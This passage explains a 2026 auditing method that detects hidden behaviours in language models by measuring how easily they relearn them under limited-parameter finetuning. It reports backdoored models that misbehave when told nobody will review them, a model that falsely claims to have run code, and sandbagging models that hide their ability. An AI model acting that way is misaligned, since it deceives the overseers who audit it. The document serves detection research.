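A newer method tests for hidden behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on open examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer updated parameters to show it widely. The auditor doesn't have to guess where the behaviour is, because the random fraction is drawn from all the trainable parameters.

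The result is a ratio:

R = e(M_p) / e(M_1)

Here e is a grading model's score for how strongly the behaviour appears, M_p is the model after training a fraction p of the parameters, and M_1 is the same model after training all of them. The auditor compares R with its value for a similar model that lacks the behaviour, or for unrelated behaviours in the same model. The choice of p matters because with too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn the behaviour equally well.

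Kane and colleagues first tested five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning with 5% of the parameters distinguished all five, even though the training examples did not include the system prompt that triggered the behaviour. The method also distinguished seven models made by other researchers from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviours.

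The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had deliberately implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but the researchers' test prompts did not reveal this. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour, compared with 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had not found in the model.

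Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor also needs examples of the kind of behaviour they are looking for, so the method can't discover behaviour they don't suspect.

None of the experiments tested sandbagging on capability evaluations. The closest behaviour was laziness, where a model completes only part of a list of tasks, and it was the hardest to detect. When Kane and colleagues compared the models without harmless controls, all five struggled to learn laziness from 5% of the parameters, including the one trained to be lazy. Models like Cedar pose a further difficulty because they give wrong answers by default and hide their ability to give right ones. Training such a model on wrong answers would reinforce its default behaviour, so training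 it on a correct demonstration is the more direct test.
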